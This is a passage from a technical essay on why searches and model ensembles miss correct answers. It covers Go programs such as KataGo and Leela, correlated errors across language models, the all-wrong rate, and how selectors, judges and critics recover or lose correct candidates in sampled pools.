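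Some programs exclude unlikely moves altogether. In *mini-max with Policy and Value network*, a thread on a mailing list for Go programmers, Yamashita (2017) relayed results for HiraBot, which searched only the policy network's top eight moves in the current position and the top four in later ones. Against its own policy network without search, HiraBot won 56% of the games when it looked one move ahead and 520 out of 540 when it looked six moves ahead. Search made the program far stronger, even though it could only play moves that the policy network already ranked in its top eight.

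Gian-Carlo Pascutto, who wrote the Go program Leela, said in the same thread that moves with a prior below 0.1% don't get searched in practice, and that he still regularly saw positions where such a move wins. In his example, Leela's policy network put 99.9% on one move and 0.1% on another, and every other move rounded to zero. Leela resigned, although one of the other moves would have won the game by half a point.

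Pascutto had tried an obvious remedy, a minimum prior for every move, without success. The search then uses visits on hundreds of poor moves and has fewer left for reading the good ones deeply. He replied, "With infinite simulations everything is easy" when another programmer pointed out that a search will eventually try everything relevant.

### Move 78

In March 2016 AlphaGo won the first three games of a match against Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles. Lee won the fourth after playing an unexpected move 78. Accounts of the match usually put AlphaGo's prior probability for this move at about 1 in 10,000. That figure is second-hand, and DeepMind's technical paper on AlphaGo came out before the match and so can't confirm it, so the figure is best treated as approximate.

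Such a prior would explain why AlphaGo did not prepare for the move, but not everything that followed, because the move's prior no longer mattered once Lee had placed the stone. WGBH's *After three losses master go player scores a win against computer* (2016) quotes Demis Hassabis, who led the team, as saying that AlphaGo made its mistake at move 79, when the value network's output was around 70%, and that the output fell sharply only at move 87. The game is often used as an example of an overlooked move, but it also shows a failure of evaluation, because for eight moves AlphaGo misjudged positions that were already on the board.

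### Finding and training on overlooked moves

KataGo, an open-source Go program by David Wu, provides better-documented cases. Its documentation shows three positions in which an older version's policy network gave the correct moves prior probabilities of 0.11%, 0.03% and 0.008%. These moves still ranked above almost every other move on the board, most of which were obviously pointless.

Training can produce such blind spots by itself. KataGo learns by playing against itself and training its policy network to predict the moves its search favours. If the search consistently undervalues a tactic, KataGo repeats the mistake in its games, and the prior probability that the policy network assigns to the tactical move falls towards zero.

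Programs of this kind therefore add noise during self-play. They replace a quarter of the prior at the current position with random amounts, which works roughly like picking ten or eleven legal moves at random and giving each about 2.5%. On an empty board, a particular move gets this extra probability in about 3% of searches. KataGo spreads half of the noise evenly and concentrates the rest on moves whose priors are low but well above those of most legal moves. If there are 20 such moves, each gets the extra probability in about a quarter of searches.

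The effect on a single search can be large. Under the assumptions used above, a search first tries a move after about 1.6 million visits if the move's prior is 0.008%, but after fewer than a hundred if it is 2.5%. For comparison, KataGo's public training project rates its networks in games with several hundred playouts per search. It is less clear whether the shaped noise makes KataGo stronger overall, since, according to its documentation, no controlled run has confirmed a benefit.

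When a noisy search finds a good move that the policy network had given a low probability, KataGo trains on that position more often. It spreads half of the training weight evenly across all fully searched positions and assigns the other half in proportion to how far the search's move probabilities differ from the policy network's. The documentation lists this among the larger improvements of the 2020 training run. KataGo later added a second policy output that learns mainly from positions where play turned out much better than the network had predicted. Using this output in the search gained roughly 40 to 90 Elo points, enough to win about 56% to 63% of games against the version without it.

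People can also supply the missing positions. KataGo's release note *Experimental Neural Nets* describes networks trained with 5% to 10% of their self-play starting from positions in outside material. KataGo still played the games itself. Some of the positions came with a "hint", an unexpected and possibly good move that the search had to examine more deeply. According to the note, the new networks might be slightly weaker in ordinary self-play, and KataGo's training history describes the results of these experiments as mixed.

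In 2021, Wu, who posts as lightvector, explained in *KataGo 1.9.0 released!* why the search has to try such a move first. A user had tried to correct KataGo's opening play by adding a bonus to moves it overlooked, but this had no effect. Wu replied that even an absurdly large bonus does nothing until the move gets at least one playout. The bonus changes how the program scores a move, much as a better selector would, so it can't help if the search never tries the move. His remedy was to start training games from the positions in question. If KataGo rated the overlooked moves as good after playing them out, it would learn to propose them.

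The most extreme test of this method used a single problem from 1713, number 120 in the collection *Igo Hatsuyoron*, which many players consider the hardest ever composed. In Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run*, Wu describes a week of training on 28 graphics processors, with about 70% of the games starting from this problem. The "guzumi", one of the strangest moves in the main line that humans already knew, appeared among KataGo's choices only in the last few days. KataGo's analysis also included new moves that changed the expected result from a Black win by three points to a White win by one or two.

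KataGo had some help from human solutions to the problem. Five-sixths of those games started from later positions, taken from earlier human solutions and from KataGo's own preferred lines. Nobody specified the best moves, but some games probably began after moves that KataGo would not yet have proposed, and the results could show that those moves worked. Wu left open whether training from the initial position alone would have explored enough.

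Adding training positions also has limits as a general fix. KataGo used to misjudge groups of stones that form a closed loop. In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu said that adding such positions by hand fixed the vast majority of these errors but did not make the network reliable on every variation. *Adversarial policies in Go* reports a new attack, unrelated to loops, on a network from December 2023, a year after this training began. The attack won 91% of games even when KataGo searched 512 visits per move.

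## When several models fail on the same task

Training KataGo on the positions it misjudged took a great deal of computing and still left gaps. Sampling from a different model takes less computing and can also add a missing candidate to the pool. If one model almost never writes a working patch for the calendar bug, another may do so half the time. This helps less the more the models' blind spots overlap.

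### What another model adds

Proposition 4 of Sunkaraneni and colleagues extends the miss probability to several proposers. Suppose there are G models, and model g gives n_g answers, each correct with probability q_g. As before, Z stands for whatever the samples have in common, and the samples are independent once Z is fixed. The chances of failure then multiply:

P(no correct candidate) = E[(1 − q_1)^(n_1) · (1 − q_2)^(n_2) · … · (1 − q_G)^(n_G)]

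A model that never solves the task (q = 0) contributes a factor of 1, no matter how many answers it gives. If any model has q above zero, its factor shrinks towards zero as it gives more answers, and so does the whole product. With enough answers from every model, the miss probability therefore approaches the probability that q is zero for all of them. Adding a model raises the ceiling only on tasks that it sometimes solves and the others never do. When the budget is limited, it can also raise the ceiling on tasks that the others almost never solve.

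Suppose three models face a benchmark of 100 tasks:

| Tasks | q for model A | q for model B | q for model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

Eight samples per task from A alone cover 79.7% of the tasks on average, just under the ceiling of 80%. Four from A and four from B cover 88.5%, with a ceiling of 90%. Three from A, three from B and two from C cover 93.9%, with a ceiling of 100%. Adding C raises the ceiling by ten points, as much as adding B does, although C has a pass@1 of 5% and B has 40%. A much stronger model, with q = 0.9 on the first 90 tasks and zero on the last ten, would not raise the ceiling of A and B.

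Splitting a fixed budget can reduce coverage. If B had been useless on every task, giving it four of the eight samples would have lowered coverage from 79.7% to 75.0%. Sunkaraneni and colleagues bound this loss in their Theorem 1 for a system that calls its models in turn. If at least one of N models succeeds with probability α or more, the probability that k calls all fail is at most (1 − α)^⌊k/N⌋, where ⌊k/N⌋ is k/N rounded down. Not knowing which model can do the task therefore multiplies the necessary number of calls by at most about N. With ten models, one of which has q = 0.5, 80 calls bring the miss probability below 0.4%.

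The variable Z matters here too. In the earlier example, a shared search missed the file with the date arithmetic one time in five. Ten models from different companies would all fail in those cases if they received the same search results, and a second search would help more than an eleventh model. *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?* (Zinner, 2026) tested panels of models with the same faulty inputs. A severe conflict in the instructions made joint failures 4.3 times as common. Milder shared errors in the evidence had at most a modest effect, and with newer models the results were compatible with no effect.

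### The all-wrong rate

When each of m models gives one answer per task, the all-wrong rate β is the share of tasks that every model fails. A router, vote or cascade can only return one of these answers, so its accuracy cannot exceed 1 − β, which is Chen's ceiling. A perfect router would reach it.

Combining models can therefore improve on the best single model by at most 1 − β minus that model's accuracy. This is the share of tasks that the best model fails and at least one other model solves. If the best model solves 80% of the tasks and β is 5%, no router, vote or cascade can gain more than 15 percentage points. *CO · FAILURE* (2026), the web page that accompanies Chen's paper, recommends counting the all-wrong tasks in a graded sample before building anything, since the count requires no training.

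β is not quite the same as blind-spot mass. Three models that each have q = 0.5 on a task will all fail it one time in eight, and the task then counts towards β although it is nobody's blind spot. On average, β is therefore at least as large as the share of tasks on which q is zero for every model.

### Why pairwise correlation cannot reveal β

Studies of model ensembles more often report the pairwise error correlation ρ. If two models have the same error rate α, their correlation is

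[P(both wrong) − α²] / [α(1 − α)]

The correlation between two models' errors is 0 when the errors are independent and 1 when the models always fail together. ρ is the average of this correlation over all pairs of models. A low ρ does not determine β, although it is an encouraging sign for combining models.

Suppose three models answer the yes-or-no questions in two benchmarks. On each benchmark, four error patterns are equally common. In the table, 1 marks a wrong answer, so 011 means the first model is right and the other two are wrong.

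| | Benchmark X | Benchmark Y |
|---|---|---|
| Error patterns | 000, 011, 101, 110 | 111, 100, 010, 001 |
| Error rate of each model | 50% | 50% |
| Both models in a pair wrong | 25% | 25% |
| ρ | 0 | 0 |
| All-wrong rate β | 0% | 25% |
| Ceiling 1 − β | 100% | 75% |
| Accuracy of a majority vote | 25% | 75% |

Statistics computed from one or two models at a time cannot distinguish X from Y, yet a perfect router would answer every question correctly on X and only three quarters of them on Y. Majority voting does better on Y, where it reaches the three-quarters ceiling, than on X, where two wrong models outvote a right one on three questions out of four. So even a designer who knew β could not tell from it whether voting is a good idea.

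Pairwise data do set some limits on β when there are few models. Suppose there are three models, the error rate is still 50%, and ρ is 0.6 for every pair, so any two models fail together on 40% of the tasks. β cannot exceed 40%, because any two models both fail every task that all three fail. It also cannot be below 30%. Out of 100 tasks, the first model fails 50. The second fails 40 of those 50, and so does the third, so all three must fail at least 30. These limits become much looser with more models.

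### Common shocks and merely hard tasks

The common-shock model is the simplest description of a shared blind spot. On a share π of the tasks every model fails. On the rest, each model fails independently with probability a. With m models,

β(m) = π + (1 − π)a^m

Each new model multiplies the second term by a and leaves the first unchanged, so β falls quickly at first and then settles at π.

Now compare a world with hard tasks but no shared blind spot. In this world no model ever fails the easy 37.5% of the tasks, and on the other 62.5% each model fails independently with probability 0.8. Set π = 0.375 and a = 0.2 in the common-shock model, and both worlds have an error rate of 50% and a ρ of 0.6. The all-wrong rates nevertheless diverge:

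| Number of models | β with common shocks | β with hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| 3 | 38.0% | 32.0% |
| 5 | 37.5% | 20.5% |
| 10 | 37.5% | 6.7% |
| 20 | 37.5% | 0.7% |

Someone who compared the models only in pairs could not tell which column applied. There is almost no reason to add a fourth model in the common-shock world, but in the other world even a twentieth is still useful.

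*CO · FAILURE* points out a related forecasting error. When there is a common shock, a standard statistical model of correlated failures, fitted to ρ, underestimates β, and the gap grows with the number of language models. A common shock may not be the language models' fault. A wrong answer key also makes them all fail, as it did in the first version of Chen's data.

### How often models make the same mistake

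In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) made the largest comparison of models' wrong answers that also looked for causes. They used answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards: Helm, with 71 models and about 14,000 questions, and HuggingFace, with 349 models and about 12,000 questions. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two picked the same wrong option on the questions both got wrong.

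When two models both answered a Helm question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Each Helm question has three wrong options, so random picks among them would match a third of the time. On HuggingFace, where most questions have ten options, the models agreed 42.3% of the time, compared with 12.7% for random picks. Every pair of models on HuggingFace and 97.5% of the pairs on Helm agreed more often than chance.

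Random picking is a weak baseline, though. Exam writers deliberately include tempting wrong options, so two human candidates working independently would also agree more than a third of the time when both are wrong. The agreement rate also counts only questions that both models get wrong, so it can be high for two models that seldom fail together, and it measures something different from ρ and β.

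The differences between pairs may be more informative. In a regression, two models from the same company agreed more often, by 6.6 percentage points on HuggingFace and 2.2 on Helm. A shared architecture added 7.6 points on HuggingFace. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for company and architecture. One unusual pair, Google's text-unicorn and palmyra-x-v3 from the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both missed, which were about 22% of all questions. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement connecting the two.

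Shared errors also make models less reliable at selecting among candidate answers. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, this method counted wrong answers as correct if they matched the grader's, and so overestimated the accuracy of models less accurate than the grader. A critic model will likewise accept a wrong candidate if it makes the same mistake as the model that proposed it.

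In their third dataset, 20 models rated 1,800 pairings of a résumé with a job description, which let them study more than two models at once. They simulated employers who each use a randomly chosen model and interview the top quarter of applicants. With 20 employers, around 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the employers had picked at random, the figure would have been 0.3%. Some of this overlap is legitimate, since 20 perfect judges would all reject the same weak applicants, but the simulation shows how slowly joint rejections can disappear as the number of employers grows.

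Models that all get a question wrong don't necessarily choose the same wrong answer. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 questions from MMLU-Pro, a large multiple-choice exam, that all 37 models in its sample got wrong. If the models had picked at random among nine wrong options, about 23% of them would have chosen the most popular one. The actual share ranged from that level to 100%, and some of the near-unanimous answers came from flaws in the test.

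*Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery* (Song, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 1,125 questions from 43 research scenarios, such as predicting the product of a chemical reaction. It compared the best models from four companies: GPT-5, Grok 4, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In chemistry and physics, the scenario scores of every pair of models had a correlation above 0.8. This shows that the same topics were hard for all four, but not that they failed the same questions. The models did make the same mistake on 4 of 22 questions about making metal-organic frameworks, a class of porous materials.

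Song and colleagues then collected the two questions from each scenario that the top models failed most often, 86 in all. Scores on this set are low partly because the questions were chosen for those failures. GPT-5-pro, a version of GPT-5 that costs 12 times as much to run and reasons for longer, correctly answered nine questions that all the other models missed. Chance may account for some of the nine, since any additional set of answers will include a few lucky ones. If most were real successes, those questions were a common shock only for the original pool. The share π depends on the set of models, and adding a sufficiently different model can reduce it.

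### What is left after adjusting for difficulty

Models could fail together because some questions are harder than others. Zinner's study, published on the website Future Shock in August 2026, tried to separate this effect from other causes of shared failure, using 395 models and 27,842 questions. It measured chance-adjusted agreement, which is how much more often two models fail together than their separate error rates would predict. The median was 0.498.

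Zinner then fitted an item-response model, a tool from educational testing. It gives each model an ability θ and each question a difficulty d and a slope s, and puts the chance of a right answer at

1 / (1 + e^(−s(θ − d)))

The important measure is the correlation between errors that this formula leaves unexplained. Its median was −0.018, so on average no correlation remained after accounting for the questions' difficulty. However, only 3,253 of the 77,815 possible pairs of models had answered enough of the same questions to be included. A second test avoided this problem by giving ten models the same 1,500 new questions. The remaining correlation in that test was small but positive, at 0.068 (interval 0.039 to 0.093).

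*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) reports a similar reversal for the Helm and HuggingFace leaderboards. When the baseline was changed only to let questions differ in difficulty, the models appeared much less similar, or even dissimilar. The size of the effect Kim and colleagues measured therefore depends heavily on how one expects independent models to behave.

Shared blind spots could be common despite the −0.018. In the common-shock model, errors are independent once the task is known, so a perfect adjustment for difficulty leaves a correlation of exactly zero, even though β never falls below π. The adjustment treats a task that every model fails as a very difficult task, and so removes the failures that set the ceiling. Difficulty is also measured relative to the models in the sample, so a question that any chemist could answer would get a high d if all 395 models missed it.

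These results rule out, at least on average, a strong tendency for particular pairs of models to share quirks that the rest of the pool lacks. That matters for choosing which models to combine, but it doesn't determine how much any combination can achieve.

### Similar texts, different bugs

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) compared what models write when there is no right answer. They gave 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models and collected 50 responses to each request from each model. They then converted the responses into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and measured their similarity on a scale where 1 is identical. The average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from Alibaba's Qwen family wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word.

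As a baseline, Jiang and colleagues used the similarity of responses to unrelated requests, which was between 0.1 and 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that this baseline is too easy to beat, because any two answers to the same request share a topic and a format. They found a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 between responses that answered the same request with different ideas. Pairs in the original study still exceeded a similarity of 0.8 two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas.

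Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Of the 750 responses, 80.5% used a river, but they also included 36 other comparisons, among them a glacier, which appeared in 22 responses. If somebody needed the glacier, eight responses drawn at random from the 750 would include it about 21% of the time, and a hundred would include it about 95% of the time. Responses can therefore be very similar overall while q for an unusual answer is still usable.

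However, most of the rare comparisons came from five models that tended to offer several metaphors in one response, and 26 of the 37 comparisons never appeared in a response that gave only one. For those 26, asking the model for a list seems to matter more than asking it again.

Models looked much less alike in a test on software flaws. Mitchell (2026) reports in *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* that the security company Echo had GLM-5.3 from Z.ai, GPT-5.6 Sol from OpenAI and Claude Mythos 5.1 from Anthropic search the same three open-source projects for vulnerabilities. After Echo removed duplicates and false alarms, 121 potential issues remained. Of these, 100 were each found by only one model, 20 by two models, and one by all three.

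Echo is a vendor with an interest in the subject. It has not named the projects because it is still disclosing the flaws to their maintainers, so outsiders can't repeat the test. Its result also lacks a comparison between repeated searches by the same model. Those searches might overlap just as little, in which case the differences would be due to chance and not to the choice of model.

More importantly, the test counts shared successes, while β depends on shared failures. The numbers are consistent with the projects containing 288 issues and each model independently finding one in six. On average, 100 issues would then be found by exactly one model, 20 by two, 1.3 by all three and 167 by none. This estimate could be far too high if some of the 121 are false alarms, or far too low if some flaws are unusually hard to find. But it shows that three models can overlap very little in what they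 find and still miss most of the issues.

### Possible causes

Several explanations for shared failures are plausible, and the evidence doesn't clearly show which are right. Song and colleagues attribute the overlap in science mainly to similar training data, since companies train on much the same books, papers and websites. If a fact or method is missing from that material, or is usually wrong there, every model will tend to lack it. Song and colleagues did not test this explanation by training models on different data. Jiang and colleagues also mention shared data, along with text generated by other models, but say the causes remain unclear because companies keep their training details secret.

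Training one model on another's output, known as distillation, can pass on mistakes as well as skills. The near-perfect match between text-unicorn and palmyra-x-v3 is hard to explain by question difficulty. A hidden common origin would explain it, but so would an error in the leaderboard's records.

Later training could also matter. Many companies use reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models towards answers that human raters prefer. Kim and colleagues cite earlier work in which models trained this way produced less varied output. If raters at different companies have similar tastes, their models could lose the same unusual answers, but this is a guess because the evidence is about individual models.

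Plain difficulty is the better-supported explanation, because both adjusted analyses removed most of the apparent similarity. Knowing which company developed a model also helps little in predicting which other models fail on the same tasks. When Zinner grouped models by their failures, the groups matched the developers hardly better than chance, scoring 0.012 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. In Kim and colleagues' regression, sharing a company had a real but small effect. Buying models from three companies therefore doesn't guarantee that their blind spots will differ.

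But difficulty only partly explains these failures, because tasks can be difficult for different reasons. A task may require long reasoning that any solver would find hard, or one fact that all the training sets lack. More reasoning could help in the first case but would do little in the second. GPT-5-pro's nine additional answers suggest that more reasoning can fix at least some of the failures in science.

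### The same wrong answer, or no right one

Nearly all these studies measure which answers models give, and provide little evidence about the other answers they could have given. Suppose three models each choose the right option on a multiple-choice question with probability 0.3 and the same wrong option with probability 0.6. At temperature 0, all three give the same wrong answer, so the question counts towards β. But eight samples from each model at temperature 1 would contain the right answer 99.98% of the time, and a good selector could find it.

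Conversely, three models might each favour a different wrong answer and never give the right one. They would show no agreement, and no selector could help. The scattered answers to some of the 160 questions in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* could be such cases, but one answer per model is not enough to tell.

The leaderboards that Kim and colleagues used have the same limitation, since they record only one answer per model and question. Repeated sampling suggests that the difference between one attempt and many is large, at least in mathematics. Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues (2025) point out in *MATH-Beyond* that many base models, which are not yet trained for reasoning, solve nearly all the questions in MATH-500 and AIME 2024 when given 1,024 attempts. The AIME result is again the weaker evidence, since 1,024 random guesses would include the right answer about 64% of the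 time. Guessing is a less likely explanation for MATH-500, where many answers are expressions rather than small whole numbers. So most questions on these benchmarks that a base model usually gets wrong are not blind spots when the model gets a thousand samples, even if other models usually give the same wrong answer.

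## Missing candidates versus wrong choices in experiments

An experimenter who keeps and grades every candidate can separate failures where the pool contained no correct candidate from failures where it contained at least one but the selector chose a wrong one. *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) calls the first kind coverage-bound and the second selection-bound. It also applies the distinction to single agents, since an agent can find a correct answer during a run and then submit a different one.

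### Eight patches for each of 500 bugs

Sunkaraneni and colleagues sorted their selector's failures on SWE-bench Verified in this way. For each of the 500 tasks, every version of the selector chose from the same eight stored patches from GPT-5.4 nano, so any difference in score between versions came from selection alone. They used the hidden tests only for scoring, and graded every patch, not just the selected one.

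Five critic calls voted on each patch, and GPT-5.4 nano also served as the comparator. A comparator's choice can depend on which patch comes first in the prompt, so GPT-5.4 nano judged every pair in both orders, and a patch won only if it was chosen both times.

| Outcome | Tasks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The selector returned a passing patch | 382 | 76.4% |
| The pool held a passing patch, but the selector returned another | 13 | 2.6% |
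| None of the eight patches passed | 105 | 21.0% |

A single run solved 335 tasks, and a perfect selector would have solved 395. Of the selector's 118 failures, 89% were therefore missing candidates.

Oracle-gap recovery puts the selector's performance into one number. It is the selector's gain over pass@1, divided by the gain a perfect selector would make on the same pool:

(76.4 − 67.0) / (79.0 − 67.0) = 9.4 / 12.0 = 78.3%

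A recovery of 100% means the selector chose a correct candidate whenever there was one, and 0% means it did only as well as a single sample. A negative recovery means it did worse than a single sample.

The recovery figure depends on the baseline. The 67.0% is the score of one run. Picking patches at random from the pool would score 68.4% on average, which seems the fairer baseline. Recovery is then 8.0/10.6, or about 75%.

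The 76.4% is also the best result from six settings of the critic stage, all tried on the same 500 tasks. This matters little, because the worst setting, which used no critics, solved only three fewer tasks. The critics were therefore nearly redundant once the comparator had ranked the patches. They helped most when they removed only patches with no approving vote. When all five votes were required, as in the theory's rule that one rejection removes a candidate, the system solved 380 tasks instead of 382, presumably because real critics reject some good patches.

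The form of the tournament mattered slightly more. Without critics, comparing all 28 pairs of patches solved 379 tasks, while a knockout tournament, which needs only seven comparisons, solved 373.

Doubling the pool to 16 patches raised coverage by 0.2 percentage points, or one task. A task with a q of 0.3 can still fail eight times in a row, but if the 105 uncovered tasks typically had a q of even 0.1, eight more patches should have solved more than half of them. Most of these tasks therefore seem to be well beyond what GPT-5.4 nano can solve at this budget, though faulty hidden tests may account for some.

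### One model's blind spots and shared ones

Sunkaraneni and colleagues also tested proposers other than GPT-5.4 nano, including Qwen3.6 and Gemma-4, but do not report how many unsolved tasks the proposers have in common.

*LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) reports another experiment on the same benchmark, which gives some idea of the overlap between models. Each pool held one patch each from Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and MiniMax M2.5. At least one of the three patches passed on 422 tasks (84.4%), while GPT-5.4 nano's pools covered 395. The three models must therefore have covered at least 27 of the 105 tasks that GPT-5.4 nano missed, even if they also covered all 395 of the others.

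At least a quarter of the 105 tasks are therefore not blind spots for all four models. The true share could be much higher, since the three models may have missed some tasks that GPT-5.4 nano solved. The three models' all-wrong rate β was 15.6%, but each model produced only one patch per task, so many of those failures may be sampling misses.

### Where selection is the bottleneck

Selection worked much less well on the three-model pools. The average patch passed 76.1% of the time and the selector's choice passed 78.2% of the time, so the selector recovered about 25% of the gap. It missed a passing patch on 31 tasks, more than twice as many as the selector for GPT-5.4 nano, although it had only three patches to choose from. The two experiments used different judges, prompts and proposers, so it isn't clear which difference was responsible.

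*GRACE* (2026) describes a system that answers questions about tables of data by generating four candidate analyses and choosing one. In 204 of its 263 decisions, at least one candidate was correct, and the selector chose a correct one in 176 of these, or 86.3%. But a random pick would have been correct in 62.9% of all decisions, compared with the selector's 66.9%, so the selector recovered only 27% of the possible gain over random choice.

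The 86.3% is misleading because many pools contain mostly correct candidates, which makes choosing correctly easy. This is also true of bug fixing. On the tasks that GPT-5.4 nano's pools covered, a random choice would have returned a passing patch about 87% of the time, and the selector did so 97% of the time.

Majority voting closes even less of the gap when the pool is very large. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) analysed public records of 10,000 answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, to each of 128 competition problems from the MATH dataset. A single answer was right 27% of the time. Coverage reached 98%, but majority-vote accuracy stayed near 43%.

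*Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) reports the opposite pattern for GPT-5.2 on problems from HMMT, a competition run by students at Harvard and MIT. The pool contained no correct answer on 57% of the problems, and the selector missed an available correct answer on only 1.1%. Some of its mistakes came from a weakness it shares with the knockout tournament above, where a correct candidate can lose early to another strong one.

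The table compares these experiments. Recovery uses the average candidate as its baseline.

| Pool | Average candidate | Selected | Selection misses | No correct candidate | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug fixes, 8 from GPT-5.4 nano | 68.4% | 76.4% | 2.6% | 21.0% | 75% |
| Bug fixes, 1 from each of 3 models | 76.1% | 78.2% | 6.2% | 15.6% | 25% |
| Data analysis, 4 candidates | 62.9% | 66.9% | 10.6% | 22.4% | 27% |
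| MATH, thousands of answers, majority vote | 27% | 43% | 55% | 2% | 23% |
| HMMT, GPT-5.2 | not given | 42% | 1.1% | 57% | not given |

Recovery figures from pools of different sizes are hard to compare. With ten answers per problem, coverage on the MATH problems was 61%, so a vote that scored 43% would recover 47% of the gap. Once coverage reaches 98%, the same score recovers only 23%. Recovery falls even though the vote is just as accurate, because the larger pool contains correct answers to more problems.

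The proposer also affects how much a selector can gain. In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026), two open Qwen3 models produced 16 patches for each task in SWE-bench Verified. A random patch passed 22.6% of the time for one model and 39.6% for the other, while a perfect selector would have reached 51.4% and 65.6%. The gaps, 29 and 26 percentage points, are more than twice the gap for GPT-5.4 nano. A selector can gain more from a weak proposer that sometimes solves a task than from a strong one whose attempts at a given task nearly all succeed or nearly all fail.

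The choice of which tasks to include can also affect the diagnosis. *Rethinking Neural Decompilation* (2026) identifies selection as the "hidden bottleneck" in decompilation, which reconstructs source code from a compiled program. Its analysis draws 100 candidates per program but excludes programs for which no candidate compiles. Those programs are all coverage failures, so excluding them makes selection look like a larger part of the problem.

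### Better information for the selector

Sunkaraneni and colleagues' selector performed unevenly, recovering only 27% of the gap when Gemma-4, an open model from Google, was the proposer.

Recovery may be low partly because the comparator lacks information. The comparator prompt that Sunkaraneni and colleagues print contains the bug report and two patches, but not the surrounding code. For example, a patch to the calendar library might call a function that returns the wrong type of date, and the comparator could not tell without reading that function. When they gave the comparator access to the repository and left the pool unchanged, recovery rose from 24% to 40%.

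Those two percentages are uncertain because they imply that a single patch passes about 63.2% of the time, while the paper elsewhere lists 66.4%. Using 66.4% would make them about 5% and 25%. The improvement is similar with either baseline, at 16 or 20 percentage points.

*SWE-Master* (2026) describes a selector whose evidence is still closer to what decides the final score. A model simulates running the benchmark's tests on each patch, and the selector picks the patch with the best simulated result. As the number of attempts per task grew, the selector's score closely followed coverage. This supports the theoretical point that a selector needs information beyond the samples themselves, although here the information came from a trained simulator rather than from running the tests.

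### When a judge adds little or does harm

A model acting as judge can do worse than no selection at all. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, gave 100 contest programming problems to five low-cost models, which makes 500 combinations of model and problem. Each model wrote three programs, then read all three and named the best. They also tried other ways of choosing from the same stored programs:

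| Method | Correct submissions out of 500 |
|---|---|
| One direct answer | 419 |
| The model judges its own three programs | 376 |
| The same judge, but keep the first program if it names none | 437 |
| Choose the program that passes the most public examples | 453 |

The judge lost 43 submissions compared with a single answer. Most of the damage came from calls that returned no usable choice, since keeping the first available program in those cases recovered 61 submissions. A count of selection misses would not distinguish these technical failures from bad judgement.

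Even with this repair, using the judge worked less well than using the public examples, the sample inputs and outputs that come with each problem. The judge could use these examples too, so it added computation without adding useful evidence. On mathematics problems, which have no such examples, the repaired judge got 186 of 292 submissions right and a majority vote got 182. This small difference may be due to chance, and voting took less computation.

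Critics are especially risky when there is only one candidate, because rejecting it leaves nothing else to submit. Iyengar analysed patches from an open software agent that fixed 32.5% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified with one attempt. Submitting a patch only when a judge model gave it at least a 50% chance of being right lowered the rate to 25.1%. The judge had rejected some correct patches, and rejecting wrong ones could not fix any more bugs.

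Asking more judges also helps less than it should in theory, because judges tend to make the same mistakes. Iyengar analyzed the verdicts of eight judge models on answers to MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. On average, the judges accepted 51% of the wrong answers. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges, compared with the roughly 15% expected if the judges had erred independently at that rate.

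Taking the majority of nine judge calls instead of one therefore changed the success rate on MATH-500 by at most 0.3 percentage points. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, this raised the success rate by 1.2 points with four candidates and by 4.8 points with 64. More wrong answers on GPQA than on MATH-500 fooled only a minority of the judge calls, so a majority vote could reject them.

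The best kind of selector also differs between tasks. On MATH-500, a score that combines many judges and reward models picked correct answers 86% to 93% of the time, compared with about 81% for the judges' accept-or-reject votes. On GPQA, the combined score reached about 43%, below the 46% to 49% from a single judge call. Iyengar concludes that a designer should test selectors on a small graded sample of the actual task before choosing one.

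### How an imperfect check limits a large pool

Let c and γ again be the critic's chances of rejecting a bad and a good candidate. A sample is then both correct and accepted with probability A = q(1 − γ), and wrong but accepted with probability W = (1 − q)(1 − c). If the system returns a random accepted candidate, or nothing if the critic accepts none, Iyengar proves that k samples give a correct answer with probability

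A / (A + W) · [1 − (1 − A − W)^k]

The part in square brackets is the chance that the critic accepts at least one candidate, and it approaches 1 as k grows. The fraction in front is the share of accepted candidates that are correct. It doesn't depend on k, so it sets a limit that more samples cannot raise.

Suppose a task has q = 0.05 and the critic accepts every good candidate and 10% of bad ones. With eight samples, coverage is 34% and the system succeeds 25% of the time. With a hundred samples, coverage is above 99%, but the system succeeds only 34% of the time, because bad candidates are so much more common that they make up about two-thirds of those accepted.

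Under this formula, a larger pool never lowers the chance of success. But the formula treats a wrong answer as no worse than no answer, and in practice a wrong patch can do damage. Suppose a correct answer earns one point, a wrong one costs a point and no answer scores zero. The same critic now works on a benchmark of 100 tasks, with q = 0.5 on 60 of them and q = 0 on the other 40:

| Samples per task | Correct answers | Wrong answers | Net score |
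|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0 | 7.0 | 23.0 |
| 3 | 49.6 | 15.8 | 33.8 |
| 8 | 54.5 | 28.2 | 26.2 |
| 100 | 54.5 | 45.5 | 9.1 |

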